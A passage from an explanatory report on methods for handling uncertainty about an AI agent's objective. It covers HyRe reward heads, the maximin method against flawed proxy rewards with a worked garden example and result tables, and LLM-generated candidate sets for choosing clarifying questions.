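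HyRe is the best evidence here that a modern reward model can hold many objectives with almost no extra computation. But its heads are only a sample of the objectives consistent with the feedback, and Lee, Williams and colleagues have no guarantee that the heads will stay different. On four datasets where the new data differed in kind from the training data, such as photographs from new places, reweighting the heads did not improve on weighting them equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that no combination of heads matched the new data. HyRe also uses the heads to choose a single objective, their weighted average, which it then follows. Nobody has yet shown that an agent could use disagreement among such heads to detect a dangerous action.

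### One formula for an infinite set

A program doesn't have to list a set if mathematics can identify its worst member directly. The set in the maximin method of Liu and colleagues, which contains every reward function with correlation r to a written proxy, is infinite. But for any new policy, its worst member has a simple form. With all rewards measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, it equals

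r × proxy − √(1 − r²) × u

Here u measures where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy for reasons the proxy does not explain. It is the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits in each situation, minus the average ratio and the part proportional to the proxy, with the result rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four parts of the garden, and r is 0.6.

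| Part of the garden | Proxy reward | Time under the new policy | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | 1 | 60% | −0.53 |
| Orchard | 1 | 20% | 1.73 |
| Pond | −1 | 10% | −0.60 |
| Path | −1 | 10% | −0.60 |

The proxy gives the same reward to the roses and the orchard, but the new policy strongly favours the roses. The worst case is therefore that the roses are bad and the orchard is good, which gives the policy a value of −0.09. A policy that spent 40 per cent of its time in each would have the same proxy reward, 0.6, but a worst-case value of 0.36. The formula discourages an agent from relying entirely on one of several options that look equally good.

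The program trains a second neural network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ, and improves the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It does this without ever storing the set of objectives consistent with the feedback.

Liu and colleagues tested a different flawed proxy in each of five environments. The traffic proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward was for short commutes. The pandemic proxy left out political costs. In the blood sugar task, the proxy was the expected cost to the patient, and in the tomato garden it gave a bonus for standing at the sprinkler. In the language model task, the proxy was a reward model based on a network with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one based on a network with 8 billion. In the table, "earlier" is the older method that penalises departures from the reference policy.

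| Environment | True reward: reference / earlier / maximin | Worst case: earlier / maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 / −666 / −750 | −19,600 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 / −12.8 / −11.0 | −5,310,000 / −63 |
| Blood sugar | −79,700 / −49,700 / −48,200 | −27.5 / −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 / 9.1 / 8.2 | −1.5 / −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 / 16.5 / 16.3 | −1.8 / −0.1 |

The maximin policy beat the reference policy on true reward in all five environments, while the earlier method did worse than the reference in the pandemic environment. The two methods were fairly close in the other four. On the language model task, a reward ensemble reached only 16.1.

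The worst-case figures improved greatly in two environments, but they are all negative. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so the new policy was never guaranteed to be better. The figures also exclude situations that the reference policy never visits, where nothing limits how bad the reward could be.

The maximin policy's performance depends heavily on r. In traffic, its true reward was −750 with r at 0.3 and −733 with r at 0.4, but the other six settings between 0.1 and 0.8 all gave policies worse than the reference. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case result, a criterion that does not require the true reward. In this case, selecting r this way avoided the bad settings.

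The formula makes it practical to handle an infinite set of reward functions, but it ignores most of the feedback people could give about them. The set depends on a proxy and a correlation that stay fixed during training, so a person's answers to particular comparisons cannot narrow it. If designers exclude strange reward functions by allowing only those that a neural network can represent, the simple formula may no longer apply. The agent would then have to train against an adversary that is also learning.

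### Letting a language model propose the candidates

Program synthesis needed a template before a solver could search for objectives. A language model can suggest candidates without one. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this to choose questions about vague requests. Their program repeats these steps:

1. The language model proposes 20 solutions that fit everything the user has specified.
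2. It proposes five questions.
3. The program works out how each question would be answered for each solution.
4. It asks the user the question that divides the solutions most evenly, and adds the answer to the specification.

Choosing one question takes 100 imagined answers, but this number does not depend on how many solutions are possible.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the method on a guessing game with 15 secret animals and ten questions per game. The selected questions led to the right animal sooner than questions the model chose without listing candidates. Treating all candidates as equally likely worked much better than using the model's own probabilities, which favoured the wrong animals.

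In the second test, the model wrote programs from short descriptions and asked questions about test cases, either whether a given result was correct or what the program should return for a given input. Running the candidate programs gave exact answers for step 3. After four questions on each of 48 tasks, the programs were more accurate with selected questions than with unselected ones. The experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the advantage was smaller for more capable models. A model from 2026 may therefore ask good questions without this help.

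The method's value depends on whether the 20 proposals represent the real possibilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues checked this with a separate list of 500 animals. Questions chosen with 20 proposals also narrowed the long list faster, so the sample was a good guide to which questions divide the possibilities. Asking for "diverse" animals improved coverage, especially with only ten proposals.

Dividing the possibilities well is easier than including the right one, because 20 proposals, like a small ensemble, can easily miss a rare possibility. This does little harm in the guessing game, because the model proposes new animals after every answer. An assumption that every proposal shares is more dangerous. If none of the garden robot's candidate objectives mentions birds' nests, a question about nests can't distinguish between them, so the robot will never ask one. The list of 500 animals could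 not reveal such a gap, because everyone already agreed that the answer was an animal.

The method also shares strict cutting's weakness of assuming that every answer is true, and it has no rule for when to stop asking questions. These experiments kept candidate solutions, not objectives, so the language model would need to propose scoring rules before an agent could apply maximin or minimax regret to them.

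### Keeping the set over a few features

Designers can also score behaviour with a few features that people understand, which makes the hypothesis space small enough for exact methods. The feature-based version of the method by Liu and colleagues does this, and also rules out negative weights. Memory use grows with the square of the number of features, and computing time grows with the cube. Both are trivial for the three features in their traffic proxy and manageable for thousands of features, but not for billions.

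People can also interpret the worst-case reward. In traffic, it put most of its weight on the distance between vehicles for nearly every policy tested, so the designers can see which part of the proxy to examine first.

The smaller set even produced positive guarantees. Over weighted sums of the proxy's features, the worst-case value was 0.20 standard deviations above the reference policy in traffic and 0.65 above it in the pandemic. With the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so one missing feature was enough to cancel the guarantee in both cases.

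Choosing the features is often the hardest part. Liu and colleagues did not run this version on the blood sugar task, because choosing among its many health measures would have required medical expertise. The tomato reward had no natural features to add up, and the language model's reward was a single score.

A network can learn the features instead, so no expert has to list them. The heads in DivDis are linear classifiers on top of a shared network, so they too are weighted sums, but of learned features. This allows the method to handle images and text, but designers no longer have a list they can read to see whether something important is missing.
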